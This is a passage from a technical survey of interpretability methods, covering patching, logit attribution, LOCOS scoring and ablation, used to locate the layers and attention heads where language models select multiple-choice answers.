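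If they are right, the standard pair of prompts can't separate the answer's position from its letter. Exchanging Venus and Mercury changes both, so a switch at layer 24 could mean "third option" or "C". A second set of pairs that changes only the labels separates the two. It also shows that layer 29 amplifies the answer in an ordinary lettered prompt but helps select the label in an unusual one.

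### An option chosen before the answer position

Patching at the answer position shows at which layers the choice is present there. The model may have made the choice at an earlier token in the prompt, whose state this patching does not change.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the layers where the answer is fixed in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to predict the winning option from the state at the line break after the last option and from the tokens of the answer prefix, "Answer: (". At the line break, the winner became readable in the middle layers. In the answer prefix, it became readable only in later layers, but then very clearly.

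To find out whether the probes had picked up an option or a letter, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters but kept the option texts in the same order. At the line break, the probes could no longer predict the correct letter in any layer, but in the middle layers they still predicted the position of the winning option. Close to the answer, the late layers represented the new letter, and the position became hard to read. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option and later connects it with a letter. As the earlier examples showed, probes can read an option that the model hasn't settled on, but the researchers report that swapping activations along the directions the probes had found also supported their conclusion.

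On this account, layer 24 in Olmo could be where a head brings an already chosen option to the answer position. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last token, so their experiments don't rule this out. Repeating the procedure at other positions would address this, giving a grid of layers and tokens instead of a single curve. Bhattacharyya and Wein tested two columns of such a grid. Swapping attention outputs at the word "so" or "yet" affected the answer in early to middle layers, while swapping them at the last token affected it in later layers, so the information evidently moved from that word to the last token between those two sets of layers.

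### A stronger claim about irrevocable commitment

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) proposes that transformers commit in early layers, that attention heads carry the commitment through to the output, and that no later layer reverses it, even if it is wrong. Jacopin calls this pattern "prolepsis". It is narrower than commitment in depth as defined earlier, which can happen at any layer, needs no particular heads, and requires only that no later layer reverses the commitment.

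Jacopin tested two small base models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), on tasks that included finishing a rhyming poem. He used cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into features that a researcher can suppress or add. In one poem, he suppressed the features for the natural rhyme "-out" and added the feature for "around" at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" was about 5 in 100 million at every position except the last token of the prompt, where it rose to 46%. Across 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme in Gemma, the effect peaked at the last token in 70% of cases. Most of these effects were tiny, though, and the new word's probability stayed below one in a million in 98 of the 136 cases.

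Jacopin looked for heads that carry the decision by measuring which ones changed their attention to the last prompt token during this intervention. Head 5 in layer 21 of Gemma changed most, with its attention to that token falling from 32% to 27%, followed by heads in layers 20 and 17. These figures come from a single prompt, and they show that the heads react to the edit, not that the rhyme depends on them. The first version also described the critical token as a separate planning site. Jacopin added a correction in July 2026 because it is the final prompt token, where the model predicts the next word anyway. It is therefore not obvious that a head has to carry the decision from one token to another.

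The findings about depth are also tentative. In Gemma, the logit lens showed rhyme words from layer 14 to the end, but in Llama they appeared only in layers 11 to 14. Jacopin hypothesizes that 16 layers are enough to search for a rhyme but not to commit to one. He also skipped layers in Gemma while it completed ten couplets. It rhymed twice with all layers in place, never without layers 22 to 25, and eight times without layers 24 and 25. He concludes that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment, but the difference between two rhymes and none in ten attempts could easily be chance. His confidence interval for the zero result extends to 26%, which is above the intact model's 20%.

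Jacopin tested a second task, recalling facts, only on the 16-layer Llama. He replaced the states at the subject's tokens with those from another subject. The swap changed 22.5% of predictions in the first four layers and none of 596 in the last four, and he infers that the factual answer is fixed by layer 12. A simpler reading is that the heads have already copied the information they use from the subject's tokens by then. In that case, the answer position may or may not have settled. If Llama does fix factual answers within 16 layers, the proposed minimum depth can apply only to rhymes. The heads that reacted also differed between the tasks, and in the rhyme task nearly every prompt had its own strongest head.

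In the most direct test of whether a late edit can change the answer, Jacopin added a contradictory feature to layers 23 to 25 of Gemma, at up to twice the original strength, and failed to redirect the output. But in another experiment on Gemma, he added the feature for "black" at layer 25, the last one, while suppressing the natural rhyme, and "black" reached a probability of 52%. A late edit can evidently change the word if it also suppresses the competing features. Jacopin acknowledges that resistance to late changes may be a general property of residual streams rather than an effect of dedicated heads. He chose both models because suitable transcoders existed, and they are far smaller than current ones. He also describes both tasks as close to retrieval. The study offers hypotheses about larger models but is not evidence that they fix answers early.

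### How deep the reported layers are

The table divides each reported layer number by the number of layers in the model. Sun and colleagues found their heads by restoring one component at a time in prompts where persuasion had misled the model. The fractions for their four models use the layer counts of the released 8B, 7B, 12B and 4B versions. The count of 36 for Qwen3-4B also appears in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026).

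| Model | Study | Evidence | Layer | Layers in model | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Bhattacharyya and Wein | Swapping the whole state changes the answer | about 15 | 32 | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B | Sun and colleagues | Strongest single head | 17 | 32 | 53% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Sun and colleagues | Strongest single head | 18 | 32 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Steepest change in the lens | 18 | 32 | 56% |
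| Gemma-3 12B | Sun and colleagues | Strongest single head | 29 | 48 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sun and colleagues | Two strongest heads | 24 | 36 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Steepest change in the lens | 25 | 36 | 69% |
| Olmo 7B Instruct | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Swapping the whole state changes the answer | 24 | 32 | 75% |
| Granite-3.3 2B | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Steepest change in the lens | 32 | 40 | 80% |
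| Gemma 2 2B | Jacopin | Largest change in attention | 21 | 26 | 81% |
| Olmo 7B Instruct | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Largest increases in the letter's logit | 26 and 29 | 32 | 81% and 91% |

Some researchers number layers from zero, which makes the true depth one layer greater than the fraction suggests, or two to four percentage points in these models. This matters when comparing studies. The equations of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal count from one. If Sun and colleagues count from zero, layers 17 and 18 in the two Llama models are the same layer, and so are layers 24 and 25 in the two Qwen models. Patching and the lens would then agree exactly there, so the delay of two or more layers in Olmo is not a general rule. (The model versions and tasks were not identical, so the match could also be a coincidence.)

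The decisive layer stayed the same after fine-tuning and with three to five options, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal regard it as a fixed property of each model. But Llama's layer moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which its final accuracy was only 32%, and each of their datasets contributed just 100 questions. They also suggest that the decisive layer comes earlier in larger models. They tested only four models, each from a different family, so the pattern could as easily reflect differences in design or training. Gemma-3 12B, the largest model in the table, also has its strongest head proportionally later than the 7B and 8B models studied by Sun and colleagues.

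"Late-layer" is therefore a poor description of selection. Where the evidence comes from patching, selection happens between 47% and 75% of the way through the network, and in Llama-3 8B about half the layers come after it. The term does suit amplification in Olmo and the switch to unfamiliar labels, which happened at 91% of the depth in Olmo and 82% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Selection in Granite, at 80%, might also count as late, but that figure comes only from the lens, and patching could place it earlier. For models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, a search for decision heads should run from near the middle of the network to about three-quarters of its depth. A search of only the last quarter would probably find mostly amplifiers.

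## Shortlisting heads by what they add to the answer

Finding the right layers still leaves many heads to test. Ten layers of Chinchilla contain 640 heads, and patching each one takes an extra run of the model per head and prompt. A researcher can first shorten the list with a score that covers every head in a single run. A common choice is direct logit attribution, which measures a head's direct effect. This is what the head adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, excluding its influence through later components.

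### From the final state to a score for each head

For a fixed scaling factor $s$, each logit is a sum with one term per component, just as the margin is. The contribution of one head to the logit of option $c$ is

$$d_c = \frac{1}{s}\, w_c \cdot a_T^{(\ell,h)}$$

This doesn't show what the logit would be without the head, because removing the head would change $s$ and the outputs of later layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing a single component of Chinchilla barely changed $s$, since the last layers dominate the size of the final vector. They caution that treating $s$ as constant may be inaccurate if a researcher deletes components in those layers.

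A head that raises all the options equally has no effect on the choice, so the next step is to subtract the average over the $K$ options:

$$n_c = d_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

The result is the head's net effect on option $c$. Take three heads and a question whose correct answer is A:

| Head | A | B | C | D | Average | Net effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
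| Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Z | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Head X pushes the model towards A. Head Y's raw contribution to A is nearly as large, but Y only promotes letters over other words. Head Z pushes the model away from A.

Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would have kept Y on the list. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average over the four letters because they wanted to know how Chinchilla picks one of those letters. They had found several components like Y and accepted that this method leaves them out.

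The net effect is also an average of margins, since $n_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (d_A - d_k)$. A head that only lowers D by 0.8 therefore gets a net effect of +0.2 on A, even though it doesn't help A against B. If B is the only serious rival, $d_A - d_B$ is the better score.

One prompt is not enough, because a head may favour the letter A whatever the question. Suppose it always adds 1 to A and nothing to the other letters. Its net effect on the correct answer is +0.75 when A is correct and −0.25 otherwise, which averages to zero if each letter is correct equally often. If A is correct in half the prompts, the average is +0.25 and the head looks useful.

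Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found such fixed preferences in whole layers. They studied how models come to write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation, and scored each MLP layer by its contribution to the written sign over the alternative, separately for plus and minus. When Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a plus, layer 75 pushed towards minus, by 0.72 logits on average when the plus was wrong and 1.02 when it was right. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B supported whichever sign the model was writing. Wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs about two to one across the models, so a single average over all errors could have made Qwen's layer appear to support the written sign too.

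The sign came mostly from MLPs in the last quarter of these networks, and no single attention head accounted for it. Direct attribution can score MLPs without extra computation, so a search for decision heads should include them, if only to measure how much of the answer does not come directly from heads.

### The screen of Chinchilla

Earlier circuit studies had used models about the size of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Lieberum and colleagues were the first to apply this kind of screen to a much larger model, Chinchilla. They averaged the net effect on the correct letter over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well. Of its 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. The rest came from many small contributions.

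The 80% is easy to misread because the total leaves out components that consistently lower the correct letter's score. If the positive effects summed to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the shortlist would contribute 8, more than the network's net effect of 6. The shortlist also doesn't show how many components lower that score.

The averages hid some variation between letters. Most of the 13 MLPs contributed strongly only when one or two particular letters were correct. For other letters, their contribution was small or even negative. The head with the largest direct effect, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), was a correct letter head.

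To check the list, the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components at once from one prompt into another with a different correct letter. The altered model recovered most of the accuracy it had on the source prompt, and most of the probability it had given the correct letter there. The 45 components together therefore carry the answer to the output, but they may not select it, because the test would have worked just as well if they only passed on an earlier choice.

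When Lieberum and colleagues swapped each of the 45 components on its own, the total effect matched the direct effect much less closely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, or that holding $s$ fixed may have distorted the scores.

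L24 H18 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect. It moves information from the text of the correct option to the answer position, where the correct letter heads use it to find the right label. It affects the choice almost entirely through those heads. It meets the definition of a decision head, but a slightly stricter cutoff on direct effect could have excluded it. At 30% of the network's depth, it comes well before the layers where patching located the choice in smaller models.

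A low average total effect is a poor reason to discard a head. Lieberum and colleagues considered keeping only the components that also had a high total effect, but decided against it after measuring total effects on 1,024 prompts. The effects varied widely between prompts. Head L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but still mattered on some prompts. On prompts where B was correct, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect. The researchers did not know why, but suspected that other components were making up for the altered one.

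### Contributions that later heads erase

Direct attribution assumes that whatever a head adds stays in the residual stream to the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which this assumption fails. Six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 91% of the output of head 2 in the first layer by writing in the opposite direction. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading head 2's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

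If a head adds 1.0 to a margin and later heads subtract 0.9, direct attribution gives the first head a large positive score and the later heads negative scores. The sum is correct, but the individual scores are misleading because the heads together contribute only 0.1. Across ordinary text, the early head's scores had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the later heads, which cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution on average.

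Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit the flaw. In one, about a cupboard, the next word should be "bottom" rather than "top", and the early head got a sizeable score for "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score stayed about the same, so it favoured "bottom" whatever the text was about. Four other high-scoring heads lost their scores under the same treatment.

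This example concerns one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in large ones. It does suggest an easy check of whether a head's score follows the correct answer when the prompt changes. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching.

### Why the score favours late heads

Direct attribution can also score an important head too low, and this is more likely for earlier heads. In the earlier example of states $b + u$ and $b - u$, a head in layer 24 that writes $u$ would score exactly zero, and the component in layer 26 that converts $u$ would get all the credit.

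*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) traces the error in a head's score to the final rescaling, to later attention heads that amplify or cancel the head's contribution, and to MLPs that transform it. Heads near the output have fewer components after them, so their scores are closer to their real effect. A learned linear translation such as the tuned lens can partly correct for rescaling and later attention, but not for MLPs, which are nonlinear.

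*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that a high correlation between direct attribution and patching does not bound the error. The correlation is computed over thousands of heads, most of which have effects near zero under either measure, so it could stay high even if direct attribution missed one head like L24 H18.

### A correction for depth

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a different correction. To find out why models fail on problems with many steps, they looked for "answer-writing heads", which add information about the answer directly to the residual stream. Their main example was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, at points in its written reasoning where it had to recall a name and sometimes produced the wrong one.

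Let $r$ be the residual stream at the last token after a layer's attention heads have added their outputs, $a$ the output of one of those heads, and $P(r)$ the probability that the logit lens gives to the predicted token. The score is

$$q = \frac{P(r) - P(r - a)}{P(r)}$$

Without the denominator, nearly all the top heads were in the final two or three layers. But in the lens, both the wrong name and the correct one rose from ranks beyond 10,000 to the top ten at around layers 20 to 26. With the denominator, most of the top heads were in those layers, and the strongest scored about 0.8.

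Suppose a head in layer 21 raises the lens probability of a name from 0.0002 to 0.001, and a head in layer 27 raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The differences are 0.0008 and 0.4, so the later head's unnormalised score is 500 times higher. The division reverses the order, giving normalised scores of 0.8 for the earlier head and 0.44 for the later one.

The division amounts to a change of scale. If $\Delta = \log P(r) - \log P(r-a)$ is the head's gain in log-probability, then

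$$q = 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

On any one example, ranking heads by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\Delta$. This is a good reason to normalise, because a raw difference in probability depends heavily on how probable the token already is, which depends mostly on depth.

But the score then undervalues heads that act when the token is already likely. A head that raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 scores only 0.09, although it raises the log-odds by 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the head in layer 21. Negative scores also have no lower limit. A head that cuts the probability to a fifth scores −4, which can outweigh several positive scores when averaged across examples. The logit margin between two candidates has neither problem, because logits do not level off as probabilities do.

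Li and colleagues support their score with two observations. First, the high-scoring heads lie where the lens shows the answer emerging. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score comes from the same lens. A head scores highly wherever it multiplies the lens probability, so high scores should fall in the layers where that probability climbs steeply. Second, when random tokens replaced the predicted one as a control, the highest average score was about 0.06, so the heads do not simply promote arbitrary words.

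Neither observation shows that the final answer depends on these heads, because the score subtracts a head's output from one layer's state without running the layers above. The correction is justified for raw probabilities, and the location in layers 20 to 26 is plausible. Confirming that dependence would require removing the heads chosen by each version of the score and comparing how much the model's answers get worse.

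Even if the heads do write the answer, they may not choose it. Six of the top ten were the same for correct and wrong predictions. Li and colleagues decoded the outputs of two of them in the wrong cases and found both names near the top, with the wrong one at an average rank of 2.47 and the correct one at 4.33. Since the score does not subtract a rival's share, a head that promotes both names gets full credit, like head Y in the table above. (Each set contained only ten examples, though Li and colleagues report similar results with other numbers.)

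On the same task, ranking heads by the lens probability of their output alone also selected heads in the last two layers, whereas ranking them by raw logit mostly selected heads in the first. Changing the formula therefore moved the "important" heads from one end of the network to the other. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports similar instability in a method that attributes a model's bias to individual heads. The method was supposed to show scores concentrated in late layers, but this did not happen in any of eight combinations of model, reference and labelling. In seven of them, the scores fell in earlier layers than expected by chance. Two interpretations of the reference used for comparison shared only two of their ten selected heads.

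### Scoring what a head takes from each position

Gema and colleagues extended direct attribution by splitting a head's contribution according to the position it comes from. They used this method, called logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), to look for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. The benchmark they used, NoLiMa, hides one relevant sentence in a long passage and asks a question whose wording may not overlap with it. If the sentence links a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, an important head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki".

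For an answer token $y$, the contribution that a head takes from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_{Tj}\; w_y \cdot W_{OV}\, r_j$$

where $\alpha_{Tj}$ is the head's attention to that position. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence $N$ and subtracts what a stretch of the same length elsewhere contributes on average:

$$S = \sum_{j \in N} \phi_j - \frac{|N|}{n - |N|} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_j$$

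Here $n$ is the number of positions. The final score is the average over the correct answer tokens in trials the model got right. In an illustrative example from the paper, the relevant sentence has 12 tokens and contributes 4.7, while the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The LOCOS score is about 4.5. Plain direct attribution would give the head 63, most of it from tokens outside the relevant sentence.

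To compare scores, Gema and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads on 800 new questions. They replaced each head's query with its average, so its attention no longer depended on the content at the current position. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the generated text with the correct answer. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| Basis for choosing heads | ROUGE-L with 50 heads disabled |
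|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention only, with the same comparison of positions | 0.148 |
| Attended token matches the generated token, measured on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attended token matches the generated token, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random heads | near baseline (0.358 to 0.402 over all numbers of heads) |

Disabling only the top five LOCOS heads lowered the result to 0.321. Comparing positions without looking at what the head writes (the attention-only row) accounts for about half the gap between LOCOS and the better token-matching score. Using what the head writes accounts for the rest in this model, but the two versions were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did better, lowering the result to 0.118 after 20 heads were removed, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

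This test could be circular, because removing heads that write the answer is bound to lower the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores. These heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from other parts of the text, and disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

The heads were also fairly specific to retrieval. Disabling them left arithmetic and recall of learned facts near their normal levels, but cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 8% on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. A head described in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) was not specific to its task. It ranked first for a maths task in a Qwen model, and removing it spoiled 9.2% of 120 arithmetic answers, but also up to 10.0% of answers in control tasks.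 It seems to support the answer in general, so a shortlist drawn from arithmetic alone would have been misleading about its role.

The top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B were in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time and again found the top ten in the upper layers, mostly the last few, so the concentration is probably not just an effect of the LOCOS formula. But the two top-ten lists shared only two heads, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, not that each one matters individually.

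The Gemma-3-12B list included heads in the first layer, which patching did not identify. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether these were false positives or parts of a process with enough parallel routes to survive the loss of one head. A high direct score in the first layer is especially suspect, given the erased first-layer head in the four-layer model and the first-layer heads selected using raw logits in Qwen2.5-7B.

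LOCOS compares positions rather than answers, so a head that promotes all four letters can still score highly. To compare answers C and A in the planet question, a researcher could replace $w_y$ with $w_C - w_A$ and take the text and label of option C as the relevant positions. Gema and colleagues did not test this version.

### Screening by attention or by probe

Attention patterns are the easiest to inspect, but they don't show what a head writes. In an example from Gema and colleagues, one head puts 30% of its attention on the relevant words and contributes nothing to the answer, while another puts 8% there and adds 1.3 to the answer's logit. Requiring the attended token to match the output makes attention even less useful for finding these heads when the answer is not a literal copy. The best head's score under that requirement fell from 0.97 on literal copying to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

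Sun and colleagues used both attention and patching to look for heads that read a persuasive passage. To qualify, a head had to send at least 10% of its attention from the options to the passage, and swapping its output had to shift the correct answer's probability by at least one percentage point. They needed the attention test because some heads with large effects attended mostly to the options, the instructions or the chat formatting.

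A probe trained on each head's output to predict the answer can detect a choice written in a direction that direct attribution misses, such as $u$. But as the earlier examples showed, a probe also picks up information that later layers ignore, so the most predictive heads may not be the most influential. Probes can also score well by chance. With 1,024 heads and 100 two-option test questions, the best probe will score around 66% even if every probe is useless, assuming the probes err independently.

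| Screen | What it detects | What it misses or wrongly includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Heads that attend to an option, its label or a relevant passage | Misses heads that attend weakly but write the answer. Includes heads that attend there and write nothing relevant | One run per prompt |
| Probe on head outputs | Heads whose output contains information about the answer in any direction the probe can use | Includes information that later layers ignore, and lucky results | One run per prompt, labelled examples and a trained classifier for each head |
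| Net logit contribution | Heads that directly raise one option above the others | Misses heads that act through later components. Includes contributions that later heads erase | One run per prompt for all heads |
| LOCOS | Heads that turn content at chosen positions into the answer | Misses the same indirect effects. Includes heads that promote rival answers too | One run per prompt, extra memory and a marked relevant passage |

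Patching every head also covers indirect effects, but Gema and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS on the models they tested. It therefore makes sense to screen heads first, but not to rely on a single score. For a multiple-choice task, the net logit contribution is the best score to start with, because it measures the difference between the options. The shortlist should include heads that push strongly against the correct answer as well as those that push towards it, since the former may cause the model's wrong answers on other questions.

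The shortlist should also include heads that affect the answer through other heads. Lieberum and colleagues found these by working backwards from the correct letter heads. They replaced the output of one earlier component at a time, only in the input to a correct letter head's query, and measured how far that head's attention moved to the correct label. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. Five other heads in layers 19 to 35 also stood out. Searching only among heads that write directly to the answer would have been a poor way to find them.

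## Testing the shortlist by intervention

The scores used to shortlist heads are measured on an ordinary run of the model. To find out whether the answer depends on a head, a researcher has to change the head's output and recompute the later layers. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on what replaces the original output.

### Zero, the mean or another prompt

The simplest intervention replaces the head's output with zero, but this also disturbs work unrelated to the choice, because it removes any constant part of the output that later layers rely on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies. The third option is the swap described earlier, which uses the head's output from another prompt. Researchers call this resample ablation when they draw the other prompt at random.

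All three may look like ways of deleting a head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are different amounts of one change. They worked with parts of a component whose activity is a single number, such as one neuron. Let $a$ be this number on one prompt and $a'$ its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the activity to $v$ gives a dose of

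$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the run unchanged. A dose of 0 sets the activity to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 is the full swap.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which pushes the model towards "false" four times as hard as the false statement itself does. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the correct signal. Zeroing this neuron would therefore hurt the model on true statements and help it on false ones.

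Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the prompts are balanced, but it can be far from neutral for a single pair. If the two activities are 5.1 and 4.9 and the overall mean is 4, the dose is −10. A head's output is a vector, so zero or the mean may not even lie on the line through the head's outputs on the two prompts. A swap between matched prompts is the best default for studying which option the model chooses, because its dose is known. Zeroing instead measures how well the model would do without the head.

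### Which part of the head, and where

Swapping a head's whole output doesn't show whether an effect comes from a change in the head's attention or in the content it reads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, separates the two cases with narrower patches. A key patch recomputes one head's attention scores using keys from the other run. A value patch keeps the attention weights fixed and changes only the content the head reads. If a key patch alone moves the planet answer from A to C, the head's attention selects the option. If only the value patch works, an earlier component probably left the answer where the head reads it.

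Many current models share keys and values between several heads, so editing a key or value alters more than one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output just before the layer combines the heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a blunter test of attention, which gives every earlier token equal weight. The head still produces an output, but its attention no longer depends on the text's content.

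The position of the intervention also matters, because researchers often zero a head at every token, whereas a decision head has to act at the answer position. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports that removing a set of five heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct damaged its answers to questions about clock times. Restoring the original output of the leading head, head 0 in layer 0, repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt's tokens but 6% when done at the answer positions. The model therefore needs this head, even though it isn't a decision head.

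A researcher can also use path patching to restrict a change to one route, such as the query of a single later head, and hold the other routes at their original values. Lieberum and colleagues used this method to find that L24 H18 in Chinchilla works by directing other heads. The effects of separate paths may not add up to the total effect, because later layers respond nonlinearly to combinations of changes.

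### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Patching 1,024 heads on 500 pairs of prompts takes 512,000 runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. If $a_h$ is a head's output on the prompt under test, $a'_h$ its output on the partner prompt and $M$ the margin, then

$$E_h \approx (a'_h - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_h}$$

The gradient measures how much the margin changes for a small change in a head's output. One backward pass computes it for every head, so each pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or 1,500 passes across all pairs.

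The gradient estimate is poor where the model is far from linear, which is common in attention. Suppose a later head divides its attention between labels A and C, and C's score is 4.6 higher than A's, so C gets 99% of the attention. If a swap makes C's score 4.6 lower than A's instead, C's share falls to 1%. The softmax is almost flat at 99%, so the estimated fall is about 9 percentage points instead of 98.

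Gradients can still find components that direct scores miss. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for neurons that influence which number Qwen3-4B picks when any number from 1 to 30 would do. The neuron they selected ranked first by gradient but only 31st by its direct push on the first digit, too low to be among the twenty tested from that ranking. They settled on it only after changing its activity in real runs. Attribution patching for heads should likewise produce a shortlist to test by intervention. Patching a few low-ranked heads as well would help show how many the estimate missed.

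### The restoration score

Suppose that something in a prompt, such as a misleading hint, has led the model to the wrong answer. The researcher patches a head with its output from a run without the hint and measures how far the correct answer recovers. The restoration score is the mean gain in the correct answer's probability:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ p_i^{\text{patched}}(c_i) - p_i^{\text{misled}}(c_i) \right]$$

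where $c_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$. If patching raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.80 on one question, from 0.40 to 0.45 on a second, and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55 on a third, the score is 0.23. Sun and colleagues measured recovered probability of this kind in their work on persuasion.

Here too, the same gain in the margin can change the probability by very different amounts. With two options, a gain of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7%. A head can therefore get a low score because the model gave its wrong answer a very high probability. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) prefers logits for this reason. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses a normalised margin like the measure $E$ introduced earlier, and sums log-probabilities over every token of the answer so that the measure also works for longer numbers.

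An average also doesn't show how many answers changed. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures this directly. It takes the answers that changed when a cue was added to the prompt, restores the outputs of chosen heads at the answer position to their values without the cue, and reports the share of answers that change back. Patching three heads in layers 13 and 14 reversed 17 of 76 changes caused by a suggested answer. The restoration score is best reported with the margin and the number of reversals, because a moderate average can come from reversing a few answers completely or from shifting all of them slightly.

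### Sufficiency and necessity

A head's output is sufficient for an answer, in a given setting, if copying it into a run that would otherwise give a different answer makes the model give this one. It is necessary if replacing it in a run that gives the answer makes the model stop giving that answer. These are separate experiments, and one can succeed while the other fails.

Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B to "pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", and it answered 17. When they raised the activity of their chosen neuron in layer 29 just before the answer, the model answered 15. Both answers start with 1, and the edit was no longer active when the model processed that digit, so it influenced the second digit through stored keys and values, which later heads read. After the 1, the margin of 7 over 5 was +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it.

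To trace the influence, Huang and Liu built an intermediate run that kept the edit but gave layers 32 and 33 the unedited run's values at the edited position. This returned the answer to 17. They then copied the output of head 26 in layer 33 from the intermediate run into the edited run. The margin rose from −0.030 to +0.123 and the model answered 17, so the head's output was sufficient in this setting. When they instead put the head's edited output into the intermediate run, the answer stayed at 17, so the change in head 26 was not necessary for it. Copying the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads together into the edited run also restored 17, but barely, with a margin of +0.004.

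The failure to bring back 15 is limited evidence against the head's importance, because whether a head passes a test of necessity can depend on how close the model was to a tie. The edited run was only 0.030 from a tie, while the intermediate run was about 0.2 on the other side, judging by the share of the edit's effect that the values carried. The head's effect in the first direction was 0.15, so an equal push back would not have reached the tie. Even putting back the edited outputs of all the heads in layer 33 left the margin at +0.014 and the answer at 17. With the original edit 5% stronger, the same step ended at −0.005 and the model answered 15.

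The prompt was also a special case, chosen because the edit changed its answer. Before the edit, 17 led 15 by only 0.39, while the median margin across the 18 prompts was almost 20. On another wording, where 7 led 5 by more than 10, copying the head in one direction moved the margin by +0.101 and in the other by −0.101, and the answer stayed 17 both times.

Sufficiency in one pair of prompts is also weak evidence of what a head's output represents. In the clock-time example, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested whether the early head carries the instruction to add. Copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But copying it from a control prompt that also required subtraction raised it by 1.34. The copied output evidently carried general context, so it would have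 been wrong to call the head an "addition head".

| Experiment | What a clear effect supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the head at all tokens | The model needs the head somewhere in the prompt | Where it acts, and whether it affects the choice or only the format |
| Zero it, then restore it only at the answer position | The model needs it at that position | What information it carries |
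| Copy it from a run that answers C into one that answers A | Its output can move the choice towards C | Whether other heads can do the same |
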